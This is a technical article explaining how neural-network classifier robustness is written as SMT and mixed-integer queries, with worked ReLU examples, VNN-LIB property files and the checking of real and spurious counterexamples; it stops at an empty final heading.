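# Robustness queries to SMT solvers for classification networks

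## Classifiers, adversarial points and satisfiability solvers

A robustness query is a logical formula that describes a neural network classifier, a region of inputs around a reference input, and the condition that some input in the region receives a different class from the reference input. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds them, they include an input that the network classifies differently from the reference input. If it proves that no such values exist, the network assigns the same class to every input in the region. Testing cannot prove this, because the region normally contains infinitely many inputs and only finitely many can be tested.

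### From input to label

A classification network takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each class. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the MNIST collection of handwritten digits as an example. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so a network for MNIST takes 784 brightness values between 0 and 1 and returns ten scores, one per digit.

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through layers of neurons in one direction, without loops. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Training sets the weights and biases, which are then fixed in a robustness query.

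The most convenient activation function for a solver, and a very common one in practice, is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, x). It leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative sum with zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1 turns the inputs 3 and 1 into

max(0, 2·3 − 1·1 − 1) = max(0, 4) = 4.

On the inputs 1 and 3, the same neuron has the sum 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so its output is 0. The neuron is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Solvers exploit the fact that its output is a weighted sum plus a constant while it is active, and zero while it is inactive.

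The last layer usually has no ReLU, and its sums are the class scores. In most networks the label is the class with the highest score, though Albarghouthi also describes an aircraft collision-avoidance network in which it is the class with the lowest. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax contains exponentials, which linear constraints cannot express, but it never changes the order of the scores, so a query about the label can leave it out.

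### Adversarial points and failed attacks

A classifier with good test results can still be fooled by small, well-chosen changes to its input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. They succeeded for every network and every image they studied, usually with changes too small to see. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, made handwritten digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

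Under the usual definition, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), an input is adversarial if it lies within a small distance of a natural input and the network misclassifies it. The paper adds that, in some papers, any nearby input counts if its label differs from the natural input's label. This second definition suits a solver because it requires no judgement about what an image really shows. An adversarial point here is therefore any input that lies in a given region around the reference input and is classified differently from it by the network. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies the reference input correctly. For images, the region usually consists of all inputs in which no pixel differs from the reference image by more than a limit δ.

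An attack is a program that searches for adversarial points. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the network's error fastest. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a simple and fast method for generating such points. A successful attack is conclusive, because anyone can run the network on the point and check the label.

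A failed attack establishes much less. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* that inferring robustness from it confuses the failure of a heuristic search with a statement about all inputs. The difference matters in practice because random testing can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial points as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely reaches.

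Gradients are a better guide than chance, but they can mislead. Some networks still have adversarial points, but their gradients give an attack no usable direction for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences from a leading machine-learning conference of that year and found that 7 of 9 relied on this effect. Such defences appear to defeat gradient-based attacks, but attacks that account for the effect can get around them.

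The most direct evidence that a failed attack does not prove a region robust comes from networks in which the adversarial points are known in advance. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) picked a random nearby point and a wrong label for half of their reference inputs. They trained each network to give the wrong label at the chosen point by a narrow margin and to resist attacks elsewhere. They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could still find, which left 206 hidden points in 26 networks. An attack on one of these regions can fail even though an adversarial point certainly exists there. Zhou and colleagues built the networks for this purpose, so the figure does not estimate how often ordinary networks hide such points. One sensible response, which *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends for text classifiers,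 is to report a failed attack together with the search procedure and claim no more.

### Satisfiability

To cover every input in a region, researchers turn the question into one of logic. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable if no assignment does. Take two variables, p and q, each either true or false, and the formula

(p or q) and (not p).

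It is satisfiable: let p be false and q true. Now add a third condition:

(p or q) and (not p) and (not q).

Each of the four possible assignments breaks at least one condition, so the longer formula is unsatisfiable. A single satisfying assignment is enough to prove the first formula satisfiable, but proving the longer one unsatisfiable requires ruling out all four.

With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, and a solver tries to avoid listing them all. In the example, the condition "not p" stands alone, so p must be false. The first condition then forces q to be true, which contradicts the third, so two deductions replace a search through four cases. When the solver can deduce nothing more, it picks a variable and tries one value, then the other if the first fails. This is the DPLL procedure, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It often works well on large formulas, but in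 the worst case it still goes through exponentially many assignments, and no known method always avoids this.

### Adding arithmetic

A network computes with numbers, so it is awkward to describe with a purely Boolean formula. SMT extends satisfiability to formulas whose basic statements belong to some theory, meaning that they concern numbers or other data and obey the rules for those data. The theory for ReLU networks is linear real arithmetic. Its basic statements are inequalities such as x + 3y ≤ 10, in which real-valued variables can be multiplied by constants but not by each other.

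*Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, by Barrett and Tinelli, surveys the main ways of solving such formulas, with an emphasis on splitting the work between two programs. A Boolean search engine handles "and", "or" and "not", and proposes cases. A theory solver checks whether the inequalities in a proposed case can all hold together. Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli formalised this design in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* under the name DPLL(T), where T is the theory.

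Albarghouthi works through a small instance:

x ≥ 10 and (x < 0 or y ≥ 0).

The solver first replaces the inequalities x ≥ 10, x < 0 and y ≥ 0 with the Boolean variables p, q and r, which turns the formula into "p and (q or r)". Suppose the Boolean engine proposes making p and q true. The theory solver finds that no number satisfies both x ≥ 10 and x < 0, so the solver adds the condition "not both p and q" to the Boolean formula and the engine searches again. Now p must be true, q false and r true. The theory solver finds values that fit, such as x = 10 and y = 0, so the formula is satisfiable.

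Replacing y ≥ 0 with x < 5 makes the formula unsatisfiable. The first case fails as before. The second now requires x ≥ 10 and x < 5, so it fails too, and the solver adds "not both p and r". Since p must be true, q and r must both be false, which contradicts "q or r". The Boolean engine has no cases left, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Reaching this answer requires ruling out every case, but one added condition can rule out many at once.

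The theory solver's task is a form of linear programming. A linear program is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold at once, usually with a linear expression to maximize or minimize. Every inconsistent list of linear inequalities has a short refutation, in which suitable multiples of the inequalities add up to something plainly false. For example, x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 2 add up to x + y ≥ 5, which contradicts x + y ≤ 4.

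Linear programs are also easy to solve, in the technical sense that some algorithms solve them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Industry has relied on them since the 1950s, according to the London Mathematical Society's introduction to SMT for general readers. The difficulty comes from "or". Albarghouthi points out that linear real arithmetic without "or" is solvable in polynomial time, whereas the full problem is NP-complete, like Boolean satisfiability.

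Each ReLU neuron has two possible states. Either its input sum is positive and the output equals the sum, or the sum is zero or negative and the output is zero. Once the solver has fixed a state for every neuron, only a linear program remains, but each further neuron can double the number of combinations. General-purpose SMT solvers therefore struggle with all but small networks, so researchers have built specialised ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLU directly. A more recent tool, NeuralSAT, keeps the DPLL(T) design and uses a theory solver made for neural networks, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

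### Three outcomes, and two kinds of method

In practice, a query ends in one of three ways. The solver returns "satisfiable" with an adversarial point, returns "unsatisfiable", which means the network is robust on the region, or runs out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) sets out the 2026 rules of the field's annual competition. Every query has a time limit, and a set of 100 queries might allow 3.6 minutes for each. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing. Because one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones, teams have good reason to let their tools return "unknown" rather than guess.

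A timeout is not evidence for or against robustness. The region may be robust but the proof too long to finish in time, or it may contain an adversarial point that the solver had not yet found.

A complete verifier would always reach one of the two definite answers if it had unlimited time and exact arithmetic. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of completeness for their verifier on ReLU networks: "it will always give a true or false result given enough time". An incomplete method can finish without an answer, however long its time limit. It typically replaces the network with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and possibly more. If the relaxation contains no adversarial point, neither does the region, but an adversarial point in the relaxation may exist only because of the simplification.

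A method that records only the range of each neuron can fail to certify a region that is robust. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons a and b both compute max(0, x), and the correct class's score exceeds its rival's by a − b + 0.5. Since a and b are always equal, this margin is always 0.5 and the label never changes. But the method records only that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so it calculates that the margin is between −0.5 and 1.5 and cannot rule out a change of label.

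*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports that networks trained to withstand attacks often show strong robustness under complete verifiers, but that common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some of the same inputs. A robustness figure from incomplete verifiers alone is therefore likely to be too low.

Incomplete methods are faster than complete ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai et al., 2022) describes a trade-off between soundness (never declaring a region robust when it is not), completeness, and finishing in reasonable time. Tool builders usually give up one of the three. Early tools for small networks gave up the guarantee of finishing in reasonable time, and many later ones gave up completeness to handle larger networks.

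Current tools often combine the approaches within a single query. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, does so in stages, as its developers describe in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. It first tries a fixed number of sample inputs, in case an adversarial point is easy to find. If it finds none, it computes a coarse relaxation, then a tighter one, and uses exact analysis, where possible, only if both fail to prove the property.

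## How robustness is written as a query

### Local robustness and its negation

Robustness in this sense is a property of a network around one reference input. For a reference input r and a distance δ, Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at r if it gives the same label to r and to every input x with

‖x − r‖∞ ≤ δ.

The expression ‖x − r‖∞ is the largest difference between x and r in any single coordinate. Each coordinate can therefore vary by up to δ in either direction, independently of the others, so the region is a box centred on r.

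An SMT solver cannot use this definition directly. The definition makes a claim about every x in the box, while the solver searches for one assignment of values that makes a formula true. The solver therefore receives the opposite claim:

there is an x with ‖x − r‖∞ ≤ δ that the network labels differently from r.

Local robustness has the form "if x is in the region, then x has the label of r", which is false only when some x in the region has another label. The negation therefore keeps the constraint on the region and changes only the label condition. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so refuting the negation proves robustness. The query needs no symbol for "there is", because the solver treats every variable in the formula as a value to find.

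### The example network and its query

A network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes, A and B, is small enough to write out in full:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

yA = 1

yB = h1 + h2

The label is the class with the higher score. The score of A is always 1, because all the weights leading to it are zero and its bias is 1. At the reference input (0, 0), both neurons output 0, so yB = 0 and the label is A. At (2, 1), the neurons output 3 and 1, so yB = 4 and the label is B. A robustness query tests whether any input within δ of (0, 0) has label B.

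Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, divide the constraints of such a query into four groups. For the example network they are:

| Part of the query | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Input region | −δ ≤ x1 ≤ δ, −δ ≤ x2 ≤ δ |
| Weighted sums | s1 = x1 + x2, s2 = x1 − x2, yA = 1, yB = h1 + h2 |
| ReLUs | h1 = max(0, s1), h2 = max(0, s2) |
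| Different label | yB ≥ yA |

All of these constraints must hold at the same time. The variables are x1, x2, s1, s2, h1, h2, yA and yB. The user chooses the number δ beforehand, so changing δ creates a new query.

The input region needs two inequalities per input. If inputs have a natural range, the query also keeps them within it. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and δ = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.95 can vary only from 0.85 to 1.

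Each weighted sum needs one equation. The equation is linear because training has already fixed the weights. If the weights were also unknown, the equation would multiply them by unknown inputs, which linear arithmetic does not allow.

The solver works with variables for the whole network, but only the inputs are free, because the equations determine everything else once the inputs have values. For example, with δ = 0.3 and the input (0.2, 0.1), the sums are s1 = 0.3 and s2 = 0.1, both neurons pass them on unchanged, and yB = 0.4. This assignment meets every constraint except yB ≥ yA, so it does not satisfy the query.

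Larger networks give longer queries of the same kind. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 5 inputs, 300 ReLU neurons and 5 outputs. With two variables for each ReLU neuron and one for each input and output, a query on one of these networks has 610 variables, 305 equations for weighted sums and 300 ReLU constraints. All the constraints are linear except the ReLUs and the condition on the label.

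### Rival classes

With two classes, a different label means one comparison. With more, it means that at least one rival scores as well as the reference class c, which gives a disjunction:

y1 ≥ yc or y2 ≥ yc or … (one comparison for every class other than c).

Each part compares a rival only with c. Suppose the reference image shows a 3, and at some nearby image the network gives 4 a higher score than 3, and 9 a higher score than both. The network labels the nearby image 9, but comparing 4 with 3 is enough to show that the label is no longer 3. In the ACAS Xu networks, the lowest score determines the label, so the inequalities are reversed.

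A disjunction is satisfiable exactly when at least one of its parts is, so a user can also send the solver a separate query for each rival class. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that does this when it tries to prove rules it has inferred about a network's behaviour. For a rule that predicts one class, the tool sends the solver Marabou a query for every other class. The proof is complete only if every query is unsatisfiable. If eight of nine queries for a digit classifier are unsatisfiable and the ninth times out, the user still knows that any change of label must be to the ninth rival.

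According to Ladner and colleagues, the annual verification competition requires the single disjunctive form. This form lets a solver work out once what the input region implies for the hidden neurons and reuse the result for every rival class. Separate queries may repeat that work, but each has a simpler condition on the output.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues remove the disjunction by moving it into the network. They add layers that compute a single number, which for robustness is the reference class's smallest lead over any rival:

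m = the minimum of yc − yj over all rivals j.

The query then ends with the single condition m ≤ 0. In the example network, m = 1 − h1 − h2. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) similarly handles "and" and "or" with an extra output neuron.

Encoding the disjunction as a minimum still adds ReLUs to the query, because a minimum is not a linear function. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − max(0, a − b), so each pairwise minimum needs one ReLU. With ten classes, the reference class has nine rivals, which requires eight more ReLUs. The advantage is that one procedure can handle any combination of conditions on the output. If a solver also finds the smallest value of m in the region and it is positive, that value is the smallest margin by which the reference class outscores any rival there.

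### Ties and softmax

The example query uses yB ≥ yA, which counts a tie as a change of label, whereas yB > yA would not. For this network, the choice affects the answer only at δ = 0.5, where yB can reach 1 but cannot exceed it.

Published definitions of robustness do not always match the queries used to check them. Bunel, Lu and colleagues define robustness as a strict lead for the reference class and search for a counterexample with m ≤ 0, so the query is the exact negation of the property. An earlier paper, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017), defines robustness with ≥ but also searches with ≤ 0, so a tie both satisfies the property and counts as a violation of it. Gopinath and colleagues aim to prove a strict lead but search for a rival that is strictly ahead, so a tie can remain even when every query is unsatisfiable.

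A classifier must return a label even when classes tie, and many programs return whichever tied class comes first in the list. The non-strict form of the query is the cautious choice because, if it is unsatisfiable, the reference class is strictly ahead throughout the region and the tie-breaking rule does not matter. If it is satisfiable, the solver may have found only a tie, and the user has to check which label the program returns there.

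These comparisons can leave out softmax because it keeps the scores in order, as its formula for the probability of class j shows:

pj = exp(yj) / (exp(y1) + … + exp(yk)).

All k softmax probabilities have the same positive denominator, and exp is an increasing function, so pB ≥ pA exactly when yB ≥ yA. Ehlers notes that developers often use softmax nodes in training and remove them before deployment anyway.

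This works only for questions about the order of the classes. A user might instead ask whether the probability of the reference class can fall below 0.9. With two classes, this question reduces to a linear condition, because pA ≥ 0.9 exactly when yA − yB ≥ ln 9 (about 2.2). With three or more classes, the condition contains a sum of exponentials, which a linear solver can only approximate.

### Three ways to write a ReLU

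The constraint h = max(0, s) is the only part of the network that is not linear, and how the query expresses it affects how a solver can work. The most direct way is a disjunction of two linear cases:

(s > 0 and h = s) or (s ≤ 0 and h = 0).

Any SMT solver for linear real arithmetic accepts this. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language of such solvers, Katz and colleagues wrote it as an if-then-else expression, with y for the output and x for the sum:

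```
(assert (= y (ite (>= x 0) x 0)))
```

The drawback is that the solver's Boolean engine receives only a set of separate either-or choices and may have to try every combination. The example network has four combinations, and an ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰.

*Reluplex* instead adds ReLU to the solver's theory as a basic statement. Each neuron has a pair of variables, one for the weighted sum that comes in and one for the value that goes out. ReLU(s, h) is true exactly when h = max(0, s). The two ReLU constraints of the example become

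ReLU(s1, h1) and ReLU(s2, h2),

and the query no longer contains an "or". The two cases still exist, but the solver now knows that they belong to one function and can put off choosing between them. The Reluplex algorithm is built on that possibility.

The remaining form comes from mixed-integer linear programming, which solves linear programs in which some variables may take only whole-number values. It needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the sum s, with l < 0 < u, and a variable d that is either 0 or 1. Bunel, Lu and colleagues use this version, which they take from work by Tjeng and Tedrake:

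h ≥ 0

h ≥ s

h ≤ u·d

h ≤ s − l·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the neuron is active. The last line becomes h ≤ s, which together with h ≥ s gives h = s, and h ≥ 0 then rules out a negative sum. If d = 0, the neuron is inactive. The third line becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 gives h = 0, and h ≥ s then rules out a positive sum. In both cases, the remaining inequality follows from the bounds.

The bounds come from the input region. In the example, x1 and x2 both lie between −δ and δ, so both s1 and s2 lie between −2δ and 2δ. The upper limits on h1 are therefore

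h1 ≤ 2δ·d1 and h1 ≤ s1 + 2δ·(1 − d1).

Interval arithmetic of this kind, applied layer by layer, gives bounds for every neuron in a larger network. A neuron can be encoded without a binary variable as h = s if its lower bound is positive, or as h = 0 if its upper bound is negative.

Bounds that are too narrow make the query wrong because they exclude values that the network can produce, while bounds that are too wide only make it harder to solve. Mixed-integer solvers usually begin by letting each binary variable d take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose δ = 0.4 and s1 = 0, so that the true output of the neuron is 0. If the bounds are −0.8 and 0.8, setting d1 to 0.5 lets h1 rise to 0.4. If the bounds are −1000 and 1000, h1 can rise to 500, and the solver can rule out almost nothing before it starts fixing binary variables. Katz and colleagues used a single very large constant like this, M,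 when they wrote queries for the commercial solver Gurobi.

Their experiment gives some idea of how the three forms perform. It used two ACAS Xu networks and eight simple satisfiable queries, each checking whether a given output could reach a given value, with a limit of four hours per query. With the if-then-else form, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSAT solved two queries each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Gurobi, with binary variables, solved three, all within about a second. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

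The result favours the dedicated ReLU statement, but the encoding was not the only difference between the solvers. The SMT solvers calculated with exact fractions, which is much slower than the floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex, and Katz and colleagues give this as one reason for the gap. The large constant M may also have slowed Gurobi.

Ehlers found that additional constraints can change how solvers rank. On 500 robustness queries for a network that predicts vehicle collisions, Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical. Ehlers then added linear constraints that limit each neuron's output. These constraints follow from the network and the query's conditions on inputs and outputs, so they rule out no counterexample. Both solvers became much faster because they no longer needed a long search to derive this information. In most cases, Gurobi then slightly outperformed Planet, Ehlers's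 specialised solver.

### Other regions

The box is the usual region partly because it is easy to write, but a query can use any region that linear constraints describe. One alternative limits the total change over all inputs, known as the L1 norm:

|x1 − r1| + … + |xn − rn| ≤ δ.

Absolute values are not linear, but the query can replace them by adding one variable ti per input. It requires ti ≥ xi − ri and ti ≥ ri − xi, so ti is at least |xi − ri|, the size of the change to that input. It also requires t1 + … + tn ≤ δ. These constraints allow a large change to one pixel or small changes to many, but not large changes to every pixel.

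The L2 norm, or straight-line distance, sums squares, so a solver limited to linear arithmetic cannot represent it exactly. A user can instead query the box that extends δ from the input in each coordinate, which contains the L2 ball of radius δ. If that query is unsatisfiable, the network is robust on the ball too, but an adversarial point found in the box may lie outside the ball.

Ehlers defined the allowed changes to an image with the aim of resembling real noise, such as stains on scanned paper. He started with an MNIST image of a 3 and checked whether the network could label a nearby image as a 4. In a first test, each pixel could change by up to 8% of the brightness range, except for pixels near the edge, which stayed fixed. Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that the network labelled no such image as a 4. When the limit was 12%, Planet ran out of time after four hours.

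The second region set no direct limit on any single pixel. If np is the change to pixel p, the constraint for every pair of adjacent pixels p and q was

−0.05 ≤ np − nq ≤ 0.05.

Noise could therefore build up gradually but could not jump sharply between neighbouring pixels. Since the pixels near the border of the image could not change, the first free pixel could change by up to 0.05, the next by 0.10 and the third by 0.15, which is more than the 12% region allowed. Planet nevertheless proved in about nine minutes that no image in this region was labelled 4. Neither this region nor the 8% box contains the other, because the box allows one pixel to become brighter and its neighbour darker by the full 8%. Both proofs cover only label 4 and do not rule out the other eight wrong digits.

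A region can be defined without a reference input. One ACAS Xu property from Katz and colleagues covers every situation in which the other aircraft is nearby and approaching from the left, and requires the network to advise "strong right". The query combines ranges for distance, angles and speeds with the condition that some other advice scores at least as well. A region can also consist of several boxes joined by "or", which the competition's format allows.

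### Global robustness

Local robustness covers only inputs inside the chosen region. Katz and colleagues also define a global version, in which neither input is fixed. The query contains two copies of the network with the same weights, one receiving x and the other x′. The only constraint between the inputs is ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ. The network is ε-globally robust if corresponding scores of the two copies never differ by more than ε. The query negates this property, so the solver searches for two nearby inputs at which some score differs by more than ε.

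The definition compares scores because comparing labels would not be useful. A ReLU network's scores change continuously, so wherever the label changes, there are inputs on either side of the boundary that are arbitrarily close together. If the inputs form one connected region and the network assigns more than one label within it, then for every positive δ, some two inputs within δ of each other have different labels, and a query for such a pair is satisfiable. Limiting how much the scores can differ avoids this problem, but it doesn't guarantee that nearby inputs share a label.

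Global queries are much harder to solve than local ones. The second copy doubles the number of ReLU neurons, so the example network goes from four combinations of neuron states to sixteen. The inputs also aren't confined to a small region, which would limit the states that can occur. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

### The query as a file: VNN-LIB

Verification tools share a file format for queries called VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, describe its first version, which combines two existing standards. The network is in ONNX, a format for moving trained models between machine-learning programs. The property is in the syntax of SMT-LIB. With δ = 0.4, and with Y_0 and Y_1 for the scores of A and B, the property file for the example is:

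```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 -0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.4))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 0.4))

(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

Operators come before their arguments, so the last line means Y_1 ≥ Y_0. The file contains only the region and the condition on the label. The weighted sums and ReLUs are in the ONNX file, and each tool translates them into its own encoding. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two files are kept separate so that tools can verify the same model file that a developer deploys, instead of a copy rewritten as formulas.

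Version 1.0 left much to convention. Roy and colleagues point out that it had no formal grammar, so tools came to accept incompatible variants. It also had no precise definition of what a query means. It could even be unclear whether a file described the desired behavior or a violation of it. For a cruise-control network whose suggested acceleration should stay between −3 and 1, Demarchi and colleagues write the desired range as the property. In the competition, however, a file describes a counterexample. Under that reading, their file would be satisfiable if even one input produced an acceleration in the desired range.

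Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. It has a formal grammar and an exact meaning: a query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all its assertions true. Each file now begins with the version number and declares its networks. After the version line, the example reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
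  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] -0.4))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.4))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.4))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.4))

(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The number in square brackets after the type is the length of the list, and X[0] is its first entry. The type is also new. Choosing "real" lets the solver treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, even though the running program rounds. With a type such as "float32", the query is about the rounded arithmetic itself.

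Version 2.0 also allows several inputs and outputs, conditions on hidden layers, and more than one network. Global robustness needs the last of these. Under version 1.0, users had to merge the two copies into one larger ONNX model first, which hid from the solver that the copies were identical. Now a second declaration can refer to the first:

```
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V real [2])
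  (declare-output W real [2]))

(assert (<= (- X[0] V[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- V[0] X[0]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- X[1] V[1]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- V[1] X[1]) 0.1))

(assert (or (> (- Y[1] W[1]) 0.3)
            (> (- W[1] Y[1]) 0.3)))
```

With the declaration of f but without the earlier assertions, these lines form a query for two inputs within 0.1 of each other whose B scores differ by more than 0.3. The score of A is constant, so it needs no comparison. The "equal-to" line requires both declarations to use the same model file, so a solver can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. A similar declaration, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

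Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick but is not complete. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 file. The tools could handle most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 for unsupported constructs. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

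## What a satisfying assignment gives: the counterexample

With δ = 0.6, the query for the example network is satisfiable, and a solver might return this assignment:

| Part of the network | Values |
|---|---|
| Inputs | x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0 |
| Weighted sums | s1 = 0.6, s2 = 0.6 |
| ReLU outputs | h1 = 0.6, h2 = 0.6 |
| Scores | yA = 1, yB = 1.2 |

The assignment gives a value to every variable in the query, so it records the network's full computation on one input. B scores higher than A here, so the network labels the input (0.6, 0) as B, although it labels the reference input (0, 0) as A. The network is therefore not robust at δ = 0.6.

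### Checking a counterexample

The counterexample is the input alone, because the input and the network's weights determine all the other values in the assignment. Katz and colleagues use this fact to prove that such queries belong to NP, the class of problems in which anyone can check a "yes" answer quickly, given the right evidence. Here the evidence is the input. A user confirms that it lies in the region, runs the network on it once, and compares the resulting label with the reference label.

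None of these steps involves the solver, so a bug in the solver cannot make a false counterexample pass. Checking a counterexample also takes far less computation than finding one. For one property of an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex needed about 11 hours and 116,697 case splits to find a counterexample, which a single forward pass can check. An unsatisfiable answer comes with no input to run through the network, so a user needs other reasons to trust it.

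When a check fails, comparing the solver's values for the hidden neurons with those from the forward pass helps locate the problem. The first layer where the values differ is where the query stops matching the network. The cause may be a wrongly translated layer, a relaxation or rounding.

At δ = 0.5, a correct solver can return a point that does not change the label. The largest value of yB in the box is 2δ, reached along the whole edge x1 = δ. At this δ, B can therefore only tie with A, and the query is satisfiable only in its non-strict form. The solver may return (0.5, 0), which keeps the label A if the program breaks ties in favor of A. A user who wants a clear change of label can require a small lead, such as yB ≥ yA + 0.001.

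### Spurious counterexamples

A solver that works on a relaxation may return values that the real network cannot produce. Such an assignment is a spurious counterexample.

Take δ = 0.4. The real network is robust there, because yB cannot exceed 0.8. Now suppose the solver uses the mixed-integer form of the query and lets d1 and d2 take any value between 0 and 1. At the input (0.4, 0), both weighted sums are 0.4, and their bounds are −0.8 and 0.8. With d1 = 0.75, the two upper limits on h1 are

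h1 ≤ 0.8 · 0.75 = 0.6

h1 ≤ 0.4 + 0.8 · (1 − 0.75) = 0.6.

The same limits apply to h2 when d2 = 0.75. The solver can therefore set both outputs to 0.6, which makes yB = 1.2 and satisfies the relaxed query. In the real network, both outputs are 0.4 and yB is 0.8, so a forward pass exposes the error.

This failed check does not prove the region robust. At δ = 0.55, the same kind of relaxation lets yB reach 1.5 at (0.4, 0), where its real value is still 0.8. That counterexample is spurious too, but the region also contains (0.55, 0), where the real network gives B a score of 1.1, so the solver has to tighten the relaxation and search again.

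In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella built a verifier around this cycle in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks used the sigmoid activation function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a smooth curve from 0 to 1 that linear constraints cannot express exactly. They divided the curve into steps of width p. Its slope is never more than 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 within a step. The relaxed neuron can therefore return any value from the sigmoid's value at the start of the step to p/4 above it. With p = 0.5, an input between 1 and 1.5 can give any output from 0.731 to 0.856, although the real sigmoid reaches only 0.818 in that step.

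Their tool, NeVer, passed the relaxed network to a solver called HySAT. If HySAT found no violation, the real network was safe as well. Otherwise, HySAT returned an interval for each input, and NeVer ran the real network on the midpoints. If this produced a real violation, the search ended. Otherwise, NeVer divided p by 1.1 and tried again. The midpoint test can miss a real violation elsewhere in the intervals, but this only prolongs the search, because NeVer doesn't conclude that the network is safe when the test finds no violation.

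The test case was a regression network, which predicts a number instead of a class. It predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from the arm's six joint angles. All the training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and Pulina and Tacchella wanted the predictions to stay within that limit too. NeVer found a real violation of it. It proved a limit of ±0.6 metres in one round and ±0.575 metres in eleven, by which time p had fallen to about 0.19. At ±0.55 metres it found another real violation.

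Starting with a fine approximation would have been much slower. For a limit of ±0.65 metres, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. The network had only three hidden neurons, and Katz and colleagues report that the approach never handled networks with more than about 20.

NeVer refines every neuron equally, wherever the error arose. Other methods use the spurious counterexample to decide what to refine. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a method that merges neurons to make a network smaller. After a spurious counterexample, the method finds the connection whose contribution at that input was changed most by the merging, and separates the neuron at the end of that connection from those it was merged with.

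For ReLU networks, the usual refinement is a case split on an unstable neuron. NeVer2, a successor that Tacchella helped develop, uses such splits, according to its developers' description in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a solver design that accepts a point from a relaxation only after an exact forward evaluation confirms it.

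### How the competition validates counterexamples

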